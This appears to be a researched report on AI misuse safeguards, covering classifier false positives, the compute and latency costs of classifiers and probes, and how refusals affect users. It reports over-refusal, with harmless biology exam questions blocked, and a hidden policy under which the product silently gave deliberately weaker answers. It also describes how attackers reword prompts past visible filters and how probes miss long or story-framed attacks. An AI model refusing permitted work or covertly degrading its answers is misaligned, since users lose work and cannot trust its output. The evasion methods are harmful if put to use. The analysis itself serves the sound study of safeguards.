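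Some of these benchmark questions are advanced enough to touch on real hazards. A smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used ordinary coursework. An independent tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The tester gave Fable 5 each question in a fresh session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked for only the letter of the answer, and counted the question as blocked if the tool returned a usage-policy error.

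Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

| Subject | Relation to the classifiers | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | Unrelated | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | Unrelated | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | Unrelated | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Harmless, but close to a restricted subject | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless, but close to a restricted subject | 9 of 15 |
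| College medicine | Harmless, but close to a restricted subject | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | Restricted subject | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Restricted subject | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which human senses detect chemicals. Neither could help anyone make a weapon. The classifier seems to have reacted to biology in general, which fits Anthropic's description of its launch settings.

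The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects. Half of the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, and all 43 blocks fell in that half. The rate would have been 72% if the test had covered only those three subjects, and zero if it had covered only the other four subjects.

The samples are also too small for fine comparisons. The safeguards blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, a result the tester emphasizes, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The classifiers blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but that would happen about one time in five even if the true rate were 10%. Vals AI's cybersecurity questions had nearly the opposite result, possibly because the MMLU questions test factual knowledge of security, whereas Anthropic designed its classifier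 to catch offensive work such as exploiting a vulnerability.

The tester measured a single configuration once, using the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample. Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time without changing the model. The results are consistent with the broad biology classifier that Anthropic used at launch and replaced in August, so they are a poor guide to later versions.

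In the test's automated runs, a blocked question produced an error and no answer from Opus 4.8. The tester warns that one such error can halt a whole job when several AI agents work together.

### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. The product would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, rather than refuse the request or send it to another model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the original passage describing this safeguard in Anthropic's 319-page system card.

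In a passage Claburn quotes, the system card said Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or give the model a small amount of extra training. The company worried about speeding up rival developers whose powerful models might lack adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break the rules.

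Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The affected share of those organizations' own traffic could be much larger. If they sent an average amount of traffic each and accounted for all of the affected requests, at least 30% of their requests would get weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The share would be lower if they used Claude more heavily than most customers, as AI developers may well do.

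The hidden limits drew a much angrier reaction than the biology blocks. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that the visible biology and cybersecurity filters were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and considered the hidden limits the damaging part. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would also hold back people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

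Critics also worried that academic researchers would be unable to tell whether a poor result came from the model or from the hidden safeguard, Understanding AI reported. A business using Fable 5 to write training software would face the same uncertainty and might spend days looking for its own mistake.

Anthropic backed down and apologized late on June 10, the day after the launch. It said that requests flagged under this policy would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and that software connected directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card on June 11.

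*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards produce more false positives than invisible ones. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

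The argument makes sense given how people attack filters. An attacker who sees a notice knows immediately that a prompt has failed and can keep rewording it until it gets through. The developer therefore needs a wide safety margin to block slightly reworded prompts too. Without a notice, the attacker cannot tell which prompts worked, so the developer can limit blocking more closely to the requests it wants to stop. When Anthropic made the limits visible, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

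However, a low rate of hidden false positives is hard to check. Customers who don't know that their answers have been weakened can't report it, so Anthropic would have had to find most of the errors itself. A hidden error may also harm the customer more than a visible one, because a customer who sees no notice may rely on the weakened answer instead of rephrasing the question or using another product. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

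### The August biology update

Fable 5 used the broad biology classifier until August 7, except for the weeks in June when a US export-control order took the model offline. The cybersecurity classifier became stricter during that period. On August 7, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in the company's own testing.

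The new classifier allows far more everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to another model. That model is now Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the one used at launch.

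Anthropic says the remaining blocks happen because beneficial and dangerous research can look the same. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Producers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A request for help with either job could come from a drug company or from someone planning an attack.

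The 85% reduction is in all biology fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch involved dual-use or harmful requests that Anthropic still wants to block, then 10 of the 15 remaining after the update would be intended. Mistakes, by Anthropic's standard, would have fallen from 90 to 5, a reduction of 94%. If more of the original 100 were intended, fewer than 5 mistakes would remain.

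Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the request falls outside the subjects it wants to restrict, which differs from the customer's standard. If a virologist working on a vaccine asks about a restricted subject, the company considers the block correct even though the work is legitimate. The August update may therefore have removed most of the false positives in biology, as Anthropic defines them, without changing anything for that virologist. Most published rates do not separate legitimate requests outside the restricted subjects from legitimate requests within them, so it is difficult to say how much legitimate work the classifiers still block.

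Later versions kept the same approach, and many biology and cybersecurity queries still trigger fallback in Fable 5.2.

### Comparable safeguards at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also checks biology requests in stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines it only if it is. The first stage flags a lot of harmless material by design, including any biology homework. Customers notice only if the second stage also flags the conversation or the extra check causes a delay. Anthropic's first stage looks for likely jailbreaks instead of a topic, so the two companies' first-stage flag rates would not be comparable.

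Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose to give the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic. This protects everyday users more than security engineers or biologists, whose requests make up a small part of that traffic.

Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. The protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, which predates Fable 5, is consistent with that judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected more of the harmless requests than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the test could not distinguish classifier blocks from the model's own refusals.

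## How much computing and delay do safeguards add?

In early 2025, Anthropic's classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model they protected. A year later the company had cut that to about 1%, mostly by running its expensive classifier on a small share of traffic. Delay depends less on the classifier's size than on whether a product checks an answer as the model writes it or withholds the text until the check is complete.

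### Why the 2025 design added 23.7%

Running a language model costs money for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. A classifier that is itself a language model has to read the same tokens, so the company pays to process them twice. Anthropic's 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer, to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model.

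*Constitutional Classifiers* explains how Anthropic calculated its overhead of 23.7%. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, inputs averaged about 19,323 tokens and answers about 607. Anthropic priced those tokens at the rates it charges developers, first for the main model and then for the classifiers.

A simplified version with round prices gives a similar result. Suppose the main model costs 1 unit per input token and 5 per output token, and the classifiers cost 0.25 for each token they read.

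- Main model: 19,323 + (5 × 607) = 22,358
- Classifiers: 0.25 × (19,323 + 607) ≈ 4,983
- Overhead: 4,983 ÷ 22,358 ≈ 22%

Prompts account for 97% of the tokens the classifiers read, so checking less of each answer would save very little. The classifier's size affects the cost far more. At the same prices, a classifier as expensive as the main model would add 89% to the cost.

The 23.7% overhead is estimated from selling prices, not measured from Anthropic's computing costs. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after the model finishes, although Anthropic designed the classifier to check answers as they appear. Cunningham and colleagues later wrote that the overhead and the refusal rate had made the system less viable to deploy.

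### How the two-stage design works

As the first change in the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more computing than their version of the 2025 design, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier used about a third as much computing per exchange and passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the pair uses an average of 0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that total because it processes every exchange, so any further large saving had to come from it.

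A probe solves this problem because it only multiplies activations the main model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter Gemma classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

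The final system works as follows:

1. While Claude reads the prompt and writes the answer, the probe computes a score at every token from activations in all of the model's layers. The system averages recent scores so that one odd word cannot trigger it.
2. If the averaged score stays below a threshold, no further check takes place. In a month-long trial, this applied to about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
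4. The system combines the two scores: z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).
5. If the combined score is too high, the system refuses the request or stops the answer.

The scores in step 4 are logits, which are positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. Suppose a chemistry student's question gets +1 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. With a threshold of zero, the probe alone would block the question, but the combined score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, so the student gets an answer.

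Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and used less computing.

### Cost and security of each version

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system. The costs in the table are relative to their version of the 2025 design. A "serious jailbreak" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

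| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe first | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system used the least computing and had the lowest jailbreak rate, but the evidence that it uses less computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure, because the jailbreak rates depend on very few successful attacks. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in the 2025 design, two in the exchange classifier, five in the first two-stage version and one in the final system, which they attacked about 198,000 times. If the final system were only as secure as the first two-stage version, testers would still have had about a 50% chance of finding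 no more than one serious jailbreak.

Using two stages accounted for only part of the reduction in computing. The first two-stage version used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but a newer model and more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction on their own. Adding the small first-stage classifier therefore cut computing by less than a factor of two. Replacing that classifier with a probe cut it by another factor of eight.

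### How "40 times cheaper" becomes about 1%

Anthropic has said both that the final system needs 40 times less computing and that it adds about 1% to the computing required. The 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the version that needs the most computing (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43). Relative to the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold (100 ÷ 3.5).

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds roughly 1% to the computing used by the model it protects. If the 2025 design adds 23.7% and the final system uses 3.5% as much computing as that design, the final system adds 0.237 × 0.035, or about 0.8%. The two figures match only approximately because the 2026 paper used a rebuilt version of the 2025 design, with a different output classifier, to protect a newer model.

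The table applies the same conversion to a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models.

| Version | Added cost | On a $1 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | about 36% | $356 million |
| 2025 design | 23.7% | $237 million |
| Two-stage, small classifier first | about 6.6% | $66 million |
| Final system | about 1% | $10 million |

Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for Claude Opus 4.0, one of its larger models. If a model cost a fifth as much to run and the same classifier handled the same traffic, the overhead would be about 5%. Safeguards can therefore affect the price of a company's budget models more than the price of its best one.

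### The escalation rate

The cost of a two-stage system depends on how much traffic reaches the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the formula:

C = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ is the cost of the first stage, C₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the escalation rate, the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. If the first stage is a probe, C₁ is close to zero. If the probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that costs half as much as the main model, the system adds 0.055 × 50%, or 2.75%, to the main model's cost. On a $1 billion bill, that is $27.5 million.

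| Traffic passed on | Classifier costs 10% as much as the model | 50% as much | 100% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5.5% | 0.55% | 2.75% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 100% |

The escalation rate varies with a product's customers. A first stage that looks for a whole subject, such as OpenAI's filter for biology, might escalate a small share of ordinary chatbot traffic but nearly everything from a company that sells software to biologists. Using two stages would save almost no computing there. The formula also assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. If long exchanges are more likely to trigger the probe, the safeguard will use more computing than the formula predicts.

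Anthropic's 1% figure covers only classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5's safeguards cover much more, so the figure is not an estimate for them.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a compromise between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained only the last layer of the main model to recognize requests about biological weapons and reused the computation from all the earlier layers. This method performed slightly better than a separate classifier that added 25% to the computation required. They estimated that the retrained layer would add 4.25%, but this figure is only illustrative because the model's design is confidential.

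A first stage that uses little compute also creates a security risk. If an attacker's request gets past the probe, the stronger classifier never checks it. The earlier study could not measure this risk because its attackers had been trying to break a different system. The 2026 study tested it with an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the complete system.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar savings when they trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job and was nearly as accurate. Its weighted error rate was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

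Google's two-stage design uses the probe differently from Anthropic's. It allows a request when the probe's score is very low, blocks it when the score is very high, and consults the language model only when the score is in between. With Flash as the language model, the system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

That fiftieth is a share of the classifier's cost, not of Gemini's running costs. If checking every request with a comparable model doubled a product's cost, a check at a fiftieth of the price would add about 2%. This is close to Anthropic's figure, but the calculation is only a rough guide because Google's system checks only prompts and has not had the same kind of human testing.

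Developing a probe can take a lot of computing, even if running it takes little. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a few harmful sentences are easy to miss in that much text. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Training on long prompts fixed most of this but took 22 times as much computing as training on short ones. A different probe, which looks for the most suspicious short passage, cut the miss rate to 3% without any long training examples.

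When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them, while the language model, Flash, missed 21%. A company that relied on the probe alone would save money but let more of these attacks through.

OpenAI has not given a comparable percentage for its biology safeguards.

### How checks delay an answer

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. Even a safeguard that needs little computing can interfere with streaming in ways users notice, either by lengthening the delay before the first word, known as the time to first token, or by slowing the text that follows.

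Checking the prompt doesn't have to delay the first token. A small classifier can process the prompt at the same time as the main model and finish no later, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. A second stage of checking delays only the requests that reach it.

Checking the answer is harder because the text does not exist yet. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do it with a guard model, a classifier that other developers can attach to their own products. Each check took 36 milliseconds. The average answer had 160 tokens, divided into 16 chunks of about ten.

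| Method | Time added to the whole answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 36 ms | Nothing until the end, or unchecked text |
| Pause after every chunk | 576 ms | Checked text, with pauses |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens per second; 102.5 ms at 320 | Checked text, slightly behind the model |

The third method adds so little because the model takes longer to write most chunks than the guard takes to check them. A ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write at 160 tokens per second, but only 31 milliseconds at 320, so the guard starts to fall behind at the higher speed. Yu and colleagues estimated these delays by replaying stored answers, not by timing a live product.

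The table makes a single check at the end look better than it is. At 40 tokens per second, a 160-token answer takes four seconds to write. If the product holds back the whole answer until it has been checked, the user sees nothing for just over four seconds. If it checks one chunk at a time, the first words can appear after about 0.29 seconds, of which 0.25 goes to writing the chunk and 0.036 to checking it.

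Stopping a harmful answer early also saves the computing needed to generate the rest. In the same study, this saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test. When harmful requests are rare, these savings are negligible compared with the computing used to check all the harmless ones.

### Measured delays for guard models

Guard models that check every token can delay an answer if they are slower than the model they protect. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guard takes about 22 to 23 milliseconds per token, whether the answer so far is 128 or 1,024 tokens long. A model that writes 40 tokens per second takes 25 milliseconds per token, so the guard adds almost no delay. At 100 tokens per second, the model takes only 10 milliseconds per token, and waiting for the guard would more than double the time to complete an answer. The guard spends most of its time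 starting operations on the chip, and its developers expect better software to reduce this.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured delay by dividing each guard's decision time by the time the main model took to produce a token. A ratio below 1 means the guard decides faster than the model produces a token. On average, all the guards it tested kept pace with two of Meta's Llama 3 models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

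Other systems add a small delay to every token. With *ADTGuard* (2026), the time to first token for a 1,000-token prompt rose from 104 to 127 milliseconds, including the first safety decision, a difference few people would notice. Each later token also took about 2.3 milliseconds longer, so a 512-token answer took 10.8 seconds instead of 9.6, an increase of about 12%.

A safeguard that generates explanations for its decisions can still be fast if it outputs the decision first. *Protect* (2025) describes one that took a median of 65 milliseconds to label a text and 107 milliseconds to label an image, then generated its explanation while the product kept running.

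Small delays add up when an AI agent makes many requests one after another. If each of 200 requests waits 65 milliseconds for a check, the job takes 13 seconds longer. That hardly matters for an hour-long task, but a voice assistant or a tool that completes code as someone types has far less time to spare. These measurements come from research systems on particular hardware, so they show what is achievable rather than how long customers of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini wait.

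### Filters in cloud services

Businesses that rent models through a cloud service often have to choose between speed and safety. By default, Amazon's Bedrock service holds back each part of an answer until its filter has finished checking it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says this adds "some latency" but is more accurate than the alternative, an asynchronous mode.

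In asynchronous filtering, the user sees the text immediately while the check runs in the background. Microsoft promised "significant latency improvements" when it announced this option for the OpenAI models on its Azure service. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* says that text can arrive slowly and in big chunks with the default filter, and that some users have reported fixing this by switching to the asynchronous one.

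The asynchronous filter may not catch a harmful passage until the user has already read it. A brief exposure may be tolerable if the passage is an insult, but it can give an attacker enough time to copy weapons instructions.

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier was designed to avoid this by checking the answer at every token. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, *Constitutional Classifiers* found that 117 had already revealed harmful information by the time the classifier stopped them. During the earlier jailbreak contest, a flaw in the prototype let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

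### Staff and testing

Developing safeguards requires researchers, engineers and testers who try to break them. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before Fable 5's launch, one of the few staffing changes an AI company has disclosed. The company did not say how many people it moved, so the cost is unknown.

The work continued after the launch. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor reports of important jailbreaks around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time employees before accounting for holidays and sick leave. The company also promised teams dedicated to working with the US government, technical staff to help government evaluators, and computing power for government testing.

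Paying outsiders to find weaknesses has been cheap by comparison. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first jailbreak contest and another $55,000 to four winners of a public contest in February 2025. The prizes total $150,000, or 0.015% of a $1 billion computing bill. That total excludes the salaries of the employees who designed the contests, judged the entries and repaired the classifiers.

When a classifier adds only 1% to computing costs, the staff who work on safeguards may cost more than the added computing. Suppose a company employs 40 safeguards specialists at $500,000 a year each, or $20 million in total. If its annual computing bill is $1 billion, the classifier adds $10 million, half the cost of the team. For a smaller developer with a $20 million computing bill, the classifier would add only $200,000, but a team of the same size would cost as much as the entire bill. Open guard models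 and cloud filters let such a developer avoid much of this work, although it still has to choose the thresholds and deal with mistakes.

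## Do users and customers leave when an AI product refuses them?

Refusals annoy people, and in some studies they make people more likely to abandon a conversation. There is no good public estimate of how many customers then cancel. Anthropic's filters were probably the strictest of any leading developer's, yet its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter.

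### Four possible consequences

A refusal may annoy users or lead them to rate the product lower, take a single task to another model, or cancel. These outcomes cost a company very different amounts, but people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

| Consequence | What the company loses | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | Nothing directly | Experiments |
| Lower rating | Reputation and places in public rankings | Votes between two answers |
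| One task moves to another model | Payment for that task | Surveys and usage data, mostly indirect |
| Cancellation | All of the customer's future payments | Total revenue, which also depends on many other things |

Suppose a business spends $10,000 a month on a model that refuses 2% of the tasks it is given. If the business sends only those tasks to a competitor, the developer loses about $200 a month. If the business cancels, the developer loses $10,000 a month, as much as if 50 such customers had each moved only their refused tasks.

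Fallback can prevent even the smaller loss. When Claude Opus 4.8 answers a question that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, Anthropic keeps the task.

### How people rate a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a gentler refusal annoys people less. In the study, 480 people in the US each rated eight answers from simulated chatbots on scales from 1 to 7. The questions were ordinary, such as "How do vaccines work?", but the researchers gave participants roles with either a harmless or a harmful reason for asking, such as a medical student or someone writing a misleading speech.

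| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal that offers a safer topic | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

An explanation recovered about a quarter of the willingness lost to a bare refusal, and a partial answer recovered more than half. However, the partial answers were deliberately vague and did not mention that anything was missing. A participant in a short experiment may not mind, but a professional who relies on such an answer might be furious to discover the omission. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development provoked that reaction.

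Participants' assigned motives had almost no effect on their satisfaction. People playing someone with a harmful aim also preferred a full answer, so a company cannot use satisfaction scores to judge whether a refusal was right. The study also recorded what participants said they would do, not what they did, and none of them needed the answers for real work.

People also react differently when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants 18 answers each, some correct and some false. Four of the five groups also saw refusals. The refusals were due to missing or conflicting information, not safety, so the results apply only loosely to misuse safeguards.

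Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. A company that tuned its product only for satisfaction would therefore have a reason to replace refusals with false answers. Explaining refusals raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare, but when they were frequent, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Explanations may therefore do little for a biologist who gets a refusal in every session.

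Participants disliked the refusals but did not rate the system as a whole significantly lower when it refused, whether rarely or often. The exception was people with a strong preference for definite answers, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher.

### How refusals fare in votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, people send a prompt to two AI models and vote for the better answer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed almost 50,000 of these comparisons. It used a classifier to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model lacked the ability or information to answer.

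| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning a comparison by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21, after adjusting for which models were compared and for the length and relevance of their answers. One possible reason is that people accept a limit on what a model can do more readily than a judgment about their request.

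Voters were somewhat more forgiving when the request looked dangerous. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt and 7% if it had not. But the filter flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of the others were low-stakes requests, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals also won more often, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that bare refusals are the most frustrating.

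Ethical refusals have little effect on a model's overall score because they made up only 2.66% of all answers. If each one lowers the chance of winning a comparison by 37 percentage points, refusing at that rate lowers a model's overall win rate by about one percentage point. A drop that small could change the order of models in a public ranking only if they were closely matched.

Chatbot Arena also makes it unusually easy to penalize a refusal, because the voter already has a second answer on the screen and loses nothing by choosing it.

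### Whether people abandon the conversation

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used two public collections of chat logs to study what people did after a refusal, measuring whether they sent another message after the model's first response.

Comparing refused users with everyone else overstates the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whether or not they get an answer. For Koala-13B, an early open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the gap shrank to about 3 points after adjusting for what people had asked.

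Kireyev used the randomness in language models' output. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another, so comparing such conversations comes close to a real experiment. Kireyev also adjusted the estimates for each prompt's meaning and how risky a moderation filter rated it.

The method produced 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, refusals reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the results.

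| Model and conversations | Change in the share of users who continued |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 points |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 points |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o, sample with extra risky prompts | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 points (no clear effect) |

The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so the difference probably reflects who was using it. Some people give up after a refusal, while others keep trying. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of users' replies after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Extra messages may come from a frustrated customer or from someone trying to break the safeguards, so they don't always benefit the company.

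Wording seems to affect users' behavior as well as their ratings. Short refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced continuation by 16.6 points, and long ones reduced it by 9.6.

These numbers depend on how often a product refuses. Anthropic's 2026 weapons classifier would have refused 0.05% of queries. If each refusal lowered the chance that a user continued by 17.4 percentage points, refusals at that rate would end only about one conversation in 11,500. If a model refused half of a biologist's opening questions, the same effect would end about one in 11 of that biologist's conversations.

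Kireyev warns against applying the estimates to consumer products, because the people in these logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers. Abandoning a conversation is also very different from cancelling a service. Someone who leaves a conversation may start another a minute later, or may have stopped because they already had a perfect answer.

The study cites earlier research that followed people for longer. In a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. This suggests that people can give up on a tool quickly. But those failures were not safety refusals, and the figures do not show how many customers had the same failures and stayed.

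### Moving one task to another model

Many people already use several AI products, so they can take a refused question to another one without cancelling anything. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers about the products they used, 82% used at least two AI chat products and 53% used at least three.

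Censorship, a category that included over-refusal and blocked creative work, was the second most common complaint in 170 written answers about frustrations. It came up in 15.3% of them, behind made-up information at 22.4%. The censorship complaints were mostly about ChatGPT and Claude.

Even so, Claude and ChatGPT had two of the highest average satisfaction scores, 3.80 and 3.78 out of 5. Grok scored 3.50, although its users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. Permissiveness attracts some people, but only 15% of respondents used Grok, compared with 67% for ChatGPT. These comparisons are rough because only 26 people rated Grok and only six had switched to it from another main product.

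*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to build a statistical model of which prompts people send and which AI model they prefer for each one. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones but kept larger market shares because their answers were better. Weaker open models could still compete for risky prompts. If every developer had to follow the same moderation rules, proprietary models might gain even more of the market.

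This is the best evidence that refusals move some tasks to other models. It suggests that quality can matter more than strictness for most requests. But the market shares come from a model of people's votes, and voters on LMArena were not spending their own money.

Businesses can divide their work in the same way. In *One LLM to rule them all?*, a podcast recorded in May 2025, Benzell and Fradkin discuss how apps often use several models at once. An app could try a second model whenever the first one refuses, and the first model's developer might never learn why it lost the request.

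### Other reasons for switching

Kireyev points out that businesses that build products such as companion and role-play apps on other companies' models usually change much more than the refusal rate when they move from a strict model to a permissive one. Switching to another developer also changes the model's ability, style, speed and price, so the business cannot tell how much the refusals mattered.

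Price alone could explain many moves to open models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* examines usage data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same ability. The leading models also changed frequently, and no model dominated every kind of use, so high turnover among models is normal in this market regardless of refusals.

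Users also care about a model's quality. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that people's judgments of models closely followed benchmark performance, reasoning ability and how much text a model could take in at once. People's tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, length and formatting.

The most direct account of why US companies adopt Chinese open-weight models is a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. Its examples include Airbnb and DoorDash. The report attributes the trend to low cost, easy customization and good performance, and does not mention permissiveness among the reasons. Not all Chinese models are permissive. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 refused harmless requests more often than any other model.

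Customization may include loosening a model's safeguards, since anyone who can download a model can retrain it. But a company may equally want to train the model on its own documents or run it on its own computers.

### What Anthropic's revenue shows about cancellations

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the filing and the company's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Revenue grew 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. At this pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

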